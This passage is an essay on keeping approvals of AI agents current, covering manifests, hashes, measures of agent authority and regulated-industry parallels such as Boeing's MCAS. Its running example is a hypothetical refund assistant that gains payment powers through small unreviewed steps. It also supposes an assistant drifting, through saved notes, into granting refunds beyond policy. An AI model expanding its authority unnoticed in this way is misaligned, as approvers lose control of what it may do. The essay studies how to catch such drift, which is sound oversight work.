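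The reasons developers do give for changes would not always alert an approver. Developers gave reasons for 24 changes to text about permissions or operations that are hard to reverse. Only two of those reasons mentioned safety, while 13 were about improving the model's behaviour. Someone searching the repository for "safety" or "permissions" could easily miss the other changes. Comparing two manifests avoids this problem because it does not depend on how a developer described the work.

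### Hashes and what they cover

A long manifest is tedious to compare by eye, and somebody could edit the approved copy. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, helps with both problems. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files that share one. Even a tiny edit changes the code completely. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the approver keeps the hash of the approved manifest, anyone can later check whether a copy is identical. The hash doesn't show what changed, so the organisation has to keep the manifest too.

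A hash also covers only the data it is computed from. If the retailer's manifest gives the name of the instruction file but not the file's own hash, an engineer can rewrite the instructions without changing the manifest's hash. The retailer can hash only the model's name, because it does not hold the supplier's files.

*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) uses a hash to decide when an agent's consent has expired. It covers agents that call another organisation's agent under published terms, such as a ban on combining data about different customers. Before its first call, the calling agent records whether it understands and accepts each term. It attaches a capability hash, a SHA-256 hash of its model identifier, list of tools and reasoning configuration. The reasoning configuration includes the system prompt, the temperature (a setting for how random the model's choices are) and any settings for step-by-step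 reasoning or document retrieval. Kadaboina is concerned that a replacement model might read a word such as "aggregation" differently from the model that accepted the terms.

Three events require renewed consent:

- The other organisation publishes new terms. The agent compares them with the old ones and consents again.
- The capability hash changes. The agent reassesses every term, even if the terms are the same.
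- The agent starts acting for a different person. It consents afresh in that person's name.

The organisation that sets the terms can choose which changes require renewal. Kadaboina suggests that a financial service might require it after a change on either side, and a low-stakes service only when the terms change. The main weakness is that the calling agent reports its own hash and the other side cannot check it. Kadaboina leaves remote attestation, a technical proof of what is running, to later work.

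An organisation that used the capability hash for its own approvals would miss some changes. At the retailer, the hash would change at the second ticket, because of the new tool, and at the fifth, because of the new model. It would probably not change at the third, when the retailer stopped asking an employee about small refunds, or at the fourth, when it raised the limit fivefold, because the hash doesn't include approval settings or payment limits. These omissions are reasonable, since Kadaboina designed the hash to catch changes in how an agent interprets terms. But an approval also covers authority and autonomy, so a hash used for approvals should cover the whole manifest. A person should also give the renewed approval, whereas in Kadaboina's scheme the agent can renew its own consent.

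### A description in seven parts

A hash can show that two versions differ, but an approver also has to know how they differ. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe each version of a capability in seven parts. They developed the scheme for robots and tried it on simulated upgrades. In their work a capability is an installable module, such as a way of grasping objects, but the scheme also suits the refund assistant.

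| Part | What it describes | The refund assistant after the second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Input interface | The data it accepts | A customer's message and order history |
| Output interface | The results it returns | A recommended amount, and a payment if an employee clicks |
| Invocation schema | How other software calls it | The button sends an order number and an amount |
| Permission profile | What it may access or change | Reads orders; writes to payments |
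| Behavioural signature | How it has behaved in recorded runs | Rates of correct refunds, retries, rule violations and other anomalies |
| Recovery profile | How to stop it or restore the old version | Withdraw the payment credential and return to separate screens |
| Deployment metadata | Version, dependencies and where it may run | Version 1.2; payment provider; online orders only |

Much of this would appear in a good manifest. The main additions are the behavioural signature and the recovery profile, which no hash of the configuration would contain. The signature combines rates of success, retries, violations, anomalies and recovery with the time taken. Qin and colleagues treat an upgrade as suspicious if it succeeds more often but does much worse on safety-related measures. For example, a new model might choose the right refund in 97% of cases instead of 95% but try to exceed its limit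 twice as often, which would look like progress in an average score.

The engineer who added write access had no reason to consider how it would affect the recovery profile. Before that change, restoring an earlier version of the assistant undid nearly everything a bad version had done. Afterwards, restoring the earlier version would stop further mistakes, but the retailer would still have to recover the money from customers.

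The behavioural signature is harder to keep than the other parts because it has to come from actual runs and depends on which cases the testers choose. For example, recordings from the advisory period would contain no payments. Qin and colleagues' prototype leaves the signature out of the basic manifest and measures it by running each new version. An organisation could do the same and file the test results beside the manifest.

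The scheme also relies less on what developers declare. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries which found that about a third of releases broke existing uses, even though version labels are supposed to signal such changes. The approver may therefore learn little from the "Version 1.2" in the last row, even if it is accurate.

### Small edits, memory and unchanged names

A one-word edit to a prompt changes the hash just as much as a complete rewrite. In Tafreshipour and colleagues' sample, about 30% of the edits were rephrasings, formatting changes or corrections of spelling and grammar, which developers did not intend to change the prompt's meaning. If every new hash required a full review, approvers would spend much of their time on such edits. They might then start approving changes without reading them, as users of coding agents do with permission requests.

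But a small edit can be harmful. Research that Paixão and colleagues cite found that rewording or reformatting a prompt can change a model's accuracy. Tafreshipour and colleagues describe a prompt with an instruction to write code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed the number to 150 but left a later line requesting "the next 400 lines". Testing is the obvious way to tell harmful edits from harmless ones, but the researchers could run suitable tests in only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes.

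Kadaboina acknowledges the difficulty and for now requires renewed consent after any change to the hash. Giving each line of the manifest its own hash would be more workable. If the hash for the instructions changed, someone would compare the old and new texts and perhaps run some tests, whereas a change to the hash for the credentials would go straight to the approver. This reduces the work without requiring anyone to decide in advance that short edits are safe.

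Memory is harder to track. Suppose the retailer lets the assistant save notes after each conversation. A hash of the notes would change every day, so nobody would pay attention to it. But if the manifest left memory out, the assistant could gradually learn to offer full refunds to anyone who mentions a lawyer, and every line of the manifest would still match. The retailer could instead hash the rules for memory, such as what the assistant may save, for how long, and who can edit it. It could also keep dated copies of the notes so that a reviewer can see what the assistant had stored when it made a given decision. Refund limits should be in the payment system, where no note can change them. If the assistant turns its notes into a reusable skill, that skill is in effect a new set of instructions and should have its own line in the manifest.

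The manifest cannot detect changes that a supplier makes without changing the model's name. Anthropic keeps a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fixed for each version, but says that it can change the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

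That bug fix was an improvement. But suppose the refund assistant had been using one of those models to judge photographs of damaged goods. Any tests the retailer ran between the models' release on 22 September and the fix three days later would no longer have described the system in use, even though the manifest and its hash were unchanged. The approval record should therefore include the date of the tests and the exact test cases, so that somebody can repeat the tests.

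### CrowdStrike and the part that customers could not pin

A version pin is an instruction to keep using one named version of a component. It can give false reassurance if another component continues to update, as customers of the security company CrowdStrike discovered on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for attacks, had two kinds of update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could choose whether their machines ran the latest sensor release or either of the two before it. The company separately sent out "Rapid Response Content", the data that told the sensor which patterns to look for, from the cloud.

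The fault had been present since February, when sensor version 7.11 introduced a new way of detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the definition of the new detection method listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testers missed the mismatch, partly because their test content accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look for it. The first content updates that CrowdStrike sent to customers also accepted any value for that input.

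One of the updates on 19 July required a specific value for the 21st input. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but any Windows machine that had received it and was running sensor 7.11 or later was at risk. This included machines whose owners had deliberately stayed one or two releases behind, unless their version was older than 7.11.

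A manifest entry reading "Falcon sensor 7.11" would have been correct before, during and after the crash. Microsoft's certification had the same limitation. Its hardware-testing programme certifies each new Windows sensor release, and CrowdStrike says the tests use the latest content available at the time, but CrowdStrike kept changing the content after certification. The company accurately described this content as configuration data rather than code, but a change to it still crashed customers' computers.

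The incident is a close parallel for an agent whose owner pins the model while a supplier updates the tools or safety filters around it, although it involved a programming error in conventional software and the sensor gained no new authority. Listing the content version in a manifest would not have prevented the crash, but it would have shown customers that they had pinned only part of the product. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content in stages and lets customers choose where and when to install it. Customers who wait are less likely to receive a faulty update, but their machines go longer without protection against new attacks.

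## When a change makes an approval out of date

Comparing two manifests shows what has changed in an agent, but someone still has to decide whether the old approval covers the new version. The argument that it sometimes does not has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An approval rests on evidence about a stated configuration and use.
2. A later change can remove that support.
3. Whoever makes the change may not notice.
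4. An approval can therefore go out of date while the system keeps its name and its permissions.

### Objections to the argument

An approval goes out of date when the reasons for it stop applying, even if it remains formally in force. One could dispute the first premise on the grounds that an approval is a decision, and a decision stands until somebody reverses it. That is correct about formal status. The refund assistant stayed approved through all five tickets because nobody at the retailer withdrew the approval, just as a driver whose eyesight has failed may still hold a valid licence. But the driver's old eye test is no longer a reason to think he can see the road, and tests of an advisory assistant are a poor reason to let it pay out €250 unsupervised.

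The premise also seems to fail for an approver who never read the tests and agreed because the team had a good record, since changing the agent does not change the team. But few approvers mean to approve whatever the team later builds, and one who wants to give the team discretion can put that in writing. If the retailer's approval had let the team set the limit for automatic refunds anywhere up to €100, raising it from €50 to €75 would have needed no new approval. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical systems, similarly treats a claim that a system is fit to deploy as holding only for a particular configuration, set of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence.

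Developers change agents constantly, often for the better, and the second premise could seem to require a new approval for every change, even a corrected typo. Shajari avoids this result by asking separately whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it is applicable. Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired, and it is applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. A test of version 17 of a harness remains valid after the agent moves to version 18, but it may no longer apply.

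A test needs to be repeated after a change only if its result depends on what changed. Suppose the retailer has checked that its payment system rejects any refund above the limit, and has also tested how the model handles a manipulative customer. The typo affects neither result. A model update doesn't affect the first, because the payment check doesn't depend on the model, but the retailer has to repeat the second test to know whether its result still holds.

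*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also ties each change to the claims and tests it affects. A minor change may need only a few targeted tests, while a change to a robot's physical authority or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. The survey warns against releasing an update merely because it improves average benchmark performance. The refund assistant's new model might have looked like such an update to the engineer who installed it.

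The third premise can hold even though engineers know the system better than any approver does. They know what a change does to the software, but they may not know which features of the old version the approver was relying on. The engineer who gave the assistant its own payment credential understood the credential, but had no reason to know that the approver saw the lack of payment access as a safeguard. If the approval record had listed that assumption beside the credential, the engineer would probably have noticed it. The premise therefore describes a common weakness in organisations' records, and better records would make it true less often.

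Access controls determine whether the assistant can issue a refund, but the organisation still has to authorise it. If it were enough for the payment system to accept the assistant's credential, an engineer at the retailer who fixed a bug about expired sessions would have acquired the power to authorise payments.

### Changes that matter to an approval

A change is material if a stated test shows it is large enough that the existing approval no longer covers the system. The amount of code a developer changes is a bad test, because deleting one line that makes the agent get human sign-off can matter more than rewriting the whole interface.

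Shajari tests a change against what the approval depends on. A change is "authorization-relevant" if it could affect the grounds for the agent's authority. It might make evidence inapplicable, leave a claim such as "this model is accurate enough" without support, break a condition in the organisation's policy, or affect whether a particular action may go ahead. Such a change is a reason to reassess the agent's authority, and it is "authority-material" only if the reassessment alters what the agent may do.

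For example, a trading agent has standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. It prepares an $8,000 order, and the compliance team clears it but withdraws its clearance before the order goes out. The withdrawal is relevant because it stops this order, but it is not authority-material because the agent may still place other orders of the same size.

The mathematics behind this is simple to put into words. Shajari calls the authority that an agent can currently justify its "effective authority", and derives it from five inputs:

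- the ceiling declared by the person or organisation granting authority
- the current state of the agent and its surroundings
- the evidence that is both valid and applicable
- the claims which that evidence supports
- the organisation's policy on risk

As in Zhang and Zhang's model, none of the other inputs can raise the ceiling. (Shajari also numbers each successive state of authority, so that software can refuse an action cleared under an old one.)

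The approval at the retailer covered an assistant that recommends refunds, so a payment system that enforced this ceiling would have blocked the first automatic refund. The retailer's payment system enforced only the current settings. The unapproved extension is whatever those settings allow that the approval does not.

### Comparing one set of permissions with another

Measuring that gap requires a definition of when one set of permissions is larger than another. In Shajari's definition, authority A is no larger than authority B if A is no more permissive than B in any respect, so B allows every action that A allows. The respects include which actions the agent may take, on which resources, up to what value, with how much autonomy, with whose approval, in which environments and for how long. For example, authority to issue automatic refunds up to €75 is larger than authority to issue them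 up to €50 if everything else is equal.

A change often loosens one permission and tightens another. Suppose the retailer raises the limit to €75 but restricts automatic refunds to customers of at least two years. The assistant can now refund €70 to a long-standing customer, which it could not do before, but it can no longer refund €40 to a new one. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so neither is larger. Mathematicians call an ordering that allows such pairs a partial order, and Shajari calls the change a lateral reconfiguration.

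The approver has never considered unreviewed refunds of €70 to anyone, even though a manager could honestly describe this change as a tightening and the total paid out might well fall. The safe rule is to treat the part that grew as an extension, even if another part shrank. Under this rule, approvers will sometimes have to review a change that makes the system safer overall. That seems acceptable, because whether a new restriction makes up for a new power is a judgment about risk, which the organisation appointed the approver to make.

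### The five refund changes

All five of the retailer's tickets are relevant to the approval, but they affect the evidence and the assistant's authority differently. For each ticket, the table compares the authority the settings gave the assistant afterwards with its authority just before and with the approved baseline.

| Ticket | Effect on the evidence | Authority compared with the previous version | Authority compared with the baseline |
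|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Apply" button | Any evidence that staff weigh each refund came from a slower process | Same | Same |
| 2. Own payment credential | The assistant's inability to pay is no longer a safeguard | Same, with more capability | Same, with more capability |
| 3. Automatic refunds under €50 | The tests assumed that an employee would catch mistakes | Larger | Larger |
| 4. Limit raised to €250 | The approval tests covered no unreviewed refunds, large or small | Larger at each of five steps | Larger |
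| 5. New model | Tests of the old model may not apply | Same | Larger |

A reassessment after the first ticket might reasonably have led to no changes. If staff still caught planted errors with the button in place, the evidence about human review would also apply to the new screen. If they no longer caught them, the retailer would have had reason to remove the button or slow it down, even though the assistant had gained no authority.

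The second ticket is listed in the table only as a gain in capability, although a stricter reader could call access to payments a form of authority. Either way, the ticket should have gone back to the approver, because it removed a safeguard that the approval relied on.

Comparing the assistant with its previous version works least well for the new model. The €250 limit stayed the same, so the engineer could truthfully report no change in authority. But the assistant already had far more authority than the baseline allowed, and the update weakened the evidence supporting that authority. Shajari traces such cases along a chain of dependence, in which a model supports a test result, the test result supports a claim about accuracy, and the claim supports the authority to act. Replacing the model can mean that the test result no longer applies. Whether the agent should lose authority then depends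 on the remaining evidence and the organisation's policy. One option is to return the agent to making recommendations until somebody has tested the new version.

These cases suggest two questions for deciding whether a change is material. Does the agent now have more authority or autonomy than the approved baseline in any respect? Does the evidence behind the approval still apply to what the agent now does? The automatic refunds are a material change on both counts. If an assistant that still only makes recommendations were given a new model, only the second question would arise, and new tests might settle it.

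### When only the surroundings change

The evidence behind an approval can stop applying even if nobody changes the agent. If a market becomes more volatile than a trading agent's evaluators assumed, Shajari treats their evaluation as still valid but no longer applicable. The agent might then be allowed only to take smaller positions, make trades that a person approves, or give recommendations.

Suppose the refund assistant's refunds used to take three days to reach the customer, and the finance team could cancel mistakes in the meantime. The payment provider then introduces instant refunds. The retailer's manifest for the assistant doesn't change, and neither does its hash, but a mistaken refund is now much harder to recover. If the approver accepted automatic refunds partly because finance could cancel them, the approval needs to be reviewed.

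Other changes in the surroundings do not make an approval out of date. If the retailer's refund account ran out of money, the assistant could not pay anyone, but its authority would not change. Shajari classes this as feasibility. The account balance would matter only if the approval or the evidence depended on it.

An approval can reasonably depend on surroundings that change every day if the approver writes down the few assumptions that matter, preferably with a number attached, such as "finance can cancel a refund for at least 48 hours". The organisation then has to watch only those assumptions. This is only as reliable as the list, and an approver can easily leave out something that has always been true. Shajari acknowledges that finding missing dependencies and detecting unknown changes remain research problems.

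The evidence for the framework is also narrow. Shajari tested a prototype in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests mostly covered changes that alter authority and changes that the system should ignore. They show that software can apply the rules once somebody has specified the dependencies, but not that a retailer or bank would specify the right ones.

### Why small steps escape a step-by-step test

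Suppose the retailer had formally approved automatic refunds up to €50, with a rule that any rise of more than 20% needs a new approval. A manager then raises the limit by 10% every month for a year. No rise exceeds the threshold, but each one builds on the last:

€50 × 1.10¹² ≈ €157

The limit has more than tripled without a new approval. A lower threshold only slows this down. With rises of 5%, the manager would need 24 steps to pass €157. Under any rule that compares each version only with the one before it, a team can reach any limit through enough small increases, whether deliberately or by accident.

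The retailer's actual increases were larger, at 50%, 33%, 50%, 33% and 25%. A rule that flagged only increases of more than 50% would have allowed all five, although together they multiplied the limit by five.

Comparing each new limit with the approved baseline solves the problem. In the example with monthly rises, the first rise takes the limit to €55, 10% above the baseline. The second takes it to €60.50, 21% above, so the manager has to ask for approval in the second month.

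A percentage test needs two additions. The actual baseline allowed no automatic refunds, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so the organisation needs a separate rule requiring approval for the first grant of any new kind of authority. Small changes can also accumulate across different settings. If the retailer raised the limit per refund, the number of automatic refunds each shop may issue per day and the number of shops by 15% each, every change would be under 20%, but the most the assistant could pay out in a day would rise by 52%. A reviewer who checked each line of the manifest separately would miss this, so the percentage test should also cover the total amount at risk.

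One complaint about a fixed baseline is that a system which has changed legitimately for years will always be far from it, so every new change will trigger the rule. The remedy is to let each formal approval, and nothing else, set a new baseline. This leaves a smaller version of the same gap, because approved increases can still add up. If the manager asks for approval at every second rise and the approver agrees each time, six approvals of 21% lead to the same €157. That is better than no approval, since someone has considered each request, but the approver needs to see the original limit and all later ones alongside the new request to see the whole increase.

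### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who devised the five-level scale of autonomy, also propose an autonomy certificate that would lapse when an agent changes. It would state the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its environment and its technical specification, which includes the model, prompts and tools. A third party would issue the certificate. This could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

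To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a given setting. The third party would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could then read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

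A change to the specification or the environment could alter how the agent interacts with people and so invalidate the certificate. For example, Feng and colleagues note that a new tool that can manipulate a database creates new situations in which the agent might need to ask for approval. Another example is moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would have to repeat the procedure with an updated agent and case, but renewal could be faster if the updates were minor and the earlier approval made the new case easy to review.

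A level 1 certificate would have worked well for some of the refund assistant's tickets. The payment tool and the new model would each have required a renewal, and automatic refunds would have exceeded the certified level. But the certificate would probably have missed the later increases in the limit, as would any approval that records only a level.

Another weakness of the fast renewal is that Feng and colleagues do not define a minor update, and a developer who wants a quick renewal has an incentive to call an update minor. If the issuer compares each version only with the one it last renewed, a series of minor updates could add up to a different agent. The issuer could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested in full.

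### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Official investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX found that its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) gained authority while parts of the software's safety assessment still described an earlier version. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. False readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

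The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing originally designed the MAX's MCAS to act only at higher speeds, in conditions airliners do not normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, test pilots found the aircraft did not handle well near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees.

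The name MCAS stayed the same, and Boeing had already used it for a different system on a military tanker. The tanker version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the redesign, which made MCAS much more powerful. Later that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an official at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

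*Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) describes a review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who found that Boeing had not submitted documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. According to Courthouse News Service, the staff who approve the level of pilot training also told the inspector general that they were unaware of it.

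Boeing denies hiding the redesign. It told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA and foreign regulators that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched it operate in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new speed range. Both accounts can be true, because informing a test pilot of a change does not ensure that the engineer assessing its safety hears about it.

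The safety documents also lagged behind the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel that the FAA convened, found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion to low speeds. Indonesian investigators, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), found that the higher limit moved the stabiliser much further than the original safety assessment specified.

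The FAA had meant to approve two of the MAX's main safety analyses itself. In December 2016 and January 2017, it handed their final approval to the Boeing unit that certifies aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

The case strongly supports the premise that people who make or approve a change may not see its effect. The MAX's chief project engineer told the House committee that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Asked whose job it was to tell the FAA about a change, he replied that the certification plans would have to be updated. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* quotes the inspector general's later finding that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that it did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not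 identified it as a significant change.

All this happened without an obvious breach of the rules. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand the MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash.

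### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Boeing enlarged MCAS almost a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, whereas the retailer changed its assistant after the approval, when no further review was due. The FAA's final certificate therefore formally covered the enlarged MCAS, but some of the evidence was out of date, as was the FAA's early judgment that MCAS needed no detailed review. Documents went out of date even during a certification process that exists to collect them, so they can probably do so more easily once the process is over.

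The MAX also provides no evidence for or against the argument about small steps, because the maximum movement rose by more than 300% in one redesign. Almost any percentage threshold would have caught that change, so a more sensitive one would have added little. Boeing needed someone to apply a test and send the result to the right people.

Some of the poor communication was deliberate. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older function, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". The House committee says it is difficult to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate or poor judgment. An engineer who does not know what the approver relied on needs a better record, but if a team would prefer not to ask whether an approval still holds, somebody outside the team has to compare the versions.

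Updating the safety assessment might not have prevented the crashes. In December 2015, before the redesign, a Boeing engineer asked about MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". But Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, later found that the crews' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Some of the original evidence was therefore already weak before the redesign, and comparing the new version with the old one would not have revealed that.

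MCAS also followed fixed rules, so engineers could calculate how far it would move the stabiliser under a new limit. Nobody can calculate how a language model will respond to customers who learn that it now pays €250 without a check, so the retailer would need new tests, and might need to repeat them as customers changed their tactics. Unlike Boeing, however, the retailer can put the limit back to zero in an afternoon.

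## How regulated industries sort changes by the approval they need

A test for material changes shows which changes need a new approval, but an organisation also has to decide how to handle the rest. If the retailer approved the refund assistant once and for all, nobody would review the move to automatic refunds. Sending every change to the approver would make her spend much of her time on typo fixes and button colours.

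Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and banks have faced the same choice. Their rules differ widely, but together they use four classes of change.

| Class | What the team does | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Makes the change and records it | Correcting a typo on the refund screen |
| Notified | Tells the approver, before or after the release | Redesigning the screen on which staff read recommendations |
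| Approved in advance | Makes the change within limits, and after tests, that the approver has already set | Moving to a new model that passes the agreed tests |
| New approval | Waits for the approver's decision | Letting the assistant issue refunds by itself |

In the notified class, an approver needs to hear of a change before its release to object to it, because afterwards they can only ask the team to undo it.

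### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before anyone can sell them. A manufacturer generally has to apply again if it changes the device's intended use or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without applying again if it documents them in its quality records, and makers of the highest-risk devices also report these changes to the FDA periodically.

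This arrangement suits a hip implant better than software that its makers retrain every few months. Congress therefore gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* exempts a change from a new application if it is consistent with a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The device must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get an inadequate device authorised by promising to improve it.

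The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and a summary of the new version by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. It states how often it expects to make updates, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will reach every device or only some sites.
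- **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that a new version must achieve. It also covers how the manufacturer will release the update and tell users.
- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan to "improve the model" would be too vague. A change falls outside the plan if the plan does not describe it, or if the manufacturer departs from the protocol when making it. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices, including these three:

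| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while detecting nearly as many real cases | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Releasing a version for patients |
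| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the monitor and discovers that it can now predict instability as well as detect it. The manufacturer has to apply again because it wants to offer prediction as a new use and the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

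The ventilator software is advisory, like the original refund assistant, because a healthcare provider reads its recommendation and programs the machine. None of the FDA's examples involves an advisory device starting to act by itself. Such a change would presumably need a new application, as the patient version of the skin software does, because it creates risks that the plan did not address. The FDA also generally expects planned changes to keep a device within its stated uses, since new uses are hard to assess in advance.

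The monitor's manufacturer has to compare each retrained version with the original device, so that small losses of sensitivity don't add up unnoticed. The FDA also expects to review most changes to the plan itself, so the manufacturer can't quietly widen it. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device.

This class works best when the team can describe a change before making it, as with retraining on more data or replacing a model that the supplier is about to retire. It works poorly when nobody knows what a change will be used for. The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for those updates.

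### Vehicles and the software identification number

In countries that use type approval, a manufacturer has to get a new type of vehicle approved before selling it. The approval applies to every vehicle of that type and covers systems such as the brakes and steering. A manufacturer can use software updates to change how thousands of approved cars behave after selling them.

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Manufacturers have to assess every update for its effect on the type approval. According to the software company itemis, this includes updates that a mechanic installs by cable as well as those that arrive over the air. An update either leaves the existing approval unaffected or requires an extension, which means the authority formally widens its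 approval.

The manufacturer has to check whether an update adds, alters or enables any function that was absent or switched off at the time of approval. It also considers whether the approval documents need amending and whether the old test results still apply to the vehicle. An organisation's rules for AI agents could easily omit the case where an update enables an existing function. Suppose the retailer's developers had shipped the code for automatic refunds with the first version but switched it off with a feature flag. Turning on the flag would change no code, but under a rule like this one it would still count as a change to assess.

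The RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) links a vehicle's software to a particular approval. In the steering example in UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*, the number starts with "RX79" because UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and the rest identifies a version of the steering software. The manufacturer must always be able to show which software versions a number stands for.

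UL, a certification firm, advises giving each version of the software its own number, but the regulation requires a new number only when a change leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. A minor fix can therefore leave the RXSWIN unchanged, whereas any edit would change a hash. The hash is better for detecting changes, but only the RXSWIN shows an inspector whether the manufacturer thinks the approval is affected.

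An organisation with several approvers could number its agents in a similar way. At the retailer, the privacy officer might approve the data the assistant reads, while the finance director approves its access to payments. If each approval had its own number, a change to the payment tool would alter only the finance number, and the privacy officer could ignore the change.

The manufacturer decides whether an update affects the approval. The authority certifies the manufacturer's update procedures but does not review every update. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on the manufacturer to recognise important changes, as the FAA relied on Boeing. The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) reports a proposal noting that manufacturers may have to change their procedures under a newer "01 series" of the regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists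 questions from March 2026 about that series' requirements for identification numbers.

### Thresholds for banks' risk models

EU banks must hold capital to absorb losses, and they need more of it for riskier lending. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models to estimate how risky its loans are. It then weights each loan by risk and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted exposure. A model change that lowers this total lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a financial motive to make such changes.

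The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these credit-risk models in two ways. Its annexes list kinds of change and the class each belongs to. It also uses numerical thresholds to identify other changes that have a large effect.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted exposure falls by 15% for the loans the model covers, or by 1.5% for the whole banking group | Get the supervisor's permission first |
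| Risk-weighted exposure falls by at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor at least two months in advance |
| Any other change, unless the annexes put it in a higher class | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Suppose a bank has a total risk-weighted exposure of €100 billion, of which €20 billion comes from a mortgage model. If a change to the model reduces the mortgage figure by 4%, the bank can report it afterwards. A 6% reduction requires two months' notice. An 8% reduction requires permission, even though it is well below 15%, because it lowers the bank's total by €1.6 billion, or 1.6%, which is above the 1.5% threshold.

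The thresholds count only decreases, since the supervisor's main worry is that a bank will hold too little capital. For an agent that makes payments, the equivalent would be an increase in the most it could pay out in a day. The bank rules need the lists as well as the thresholds, because thresholds can miss important changes. For example, a bank could change a model so that it badly misjudged young borrowers without changing the total.

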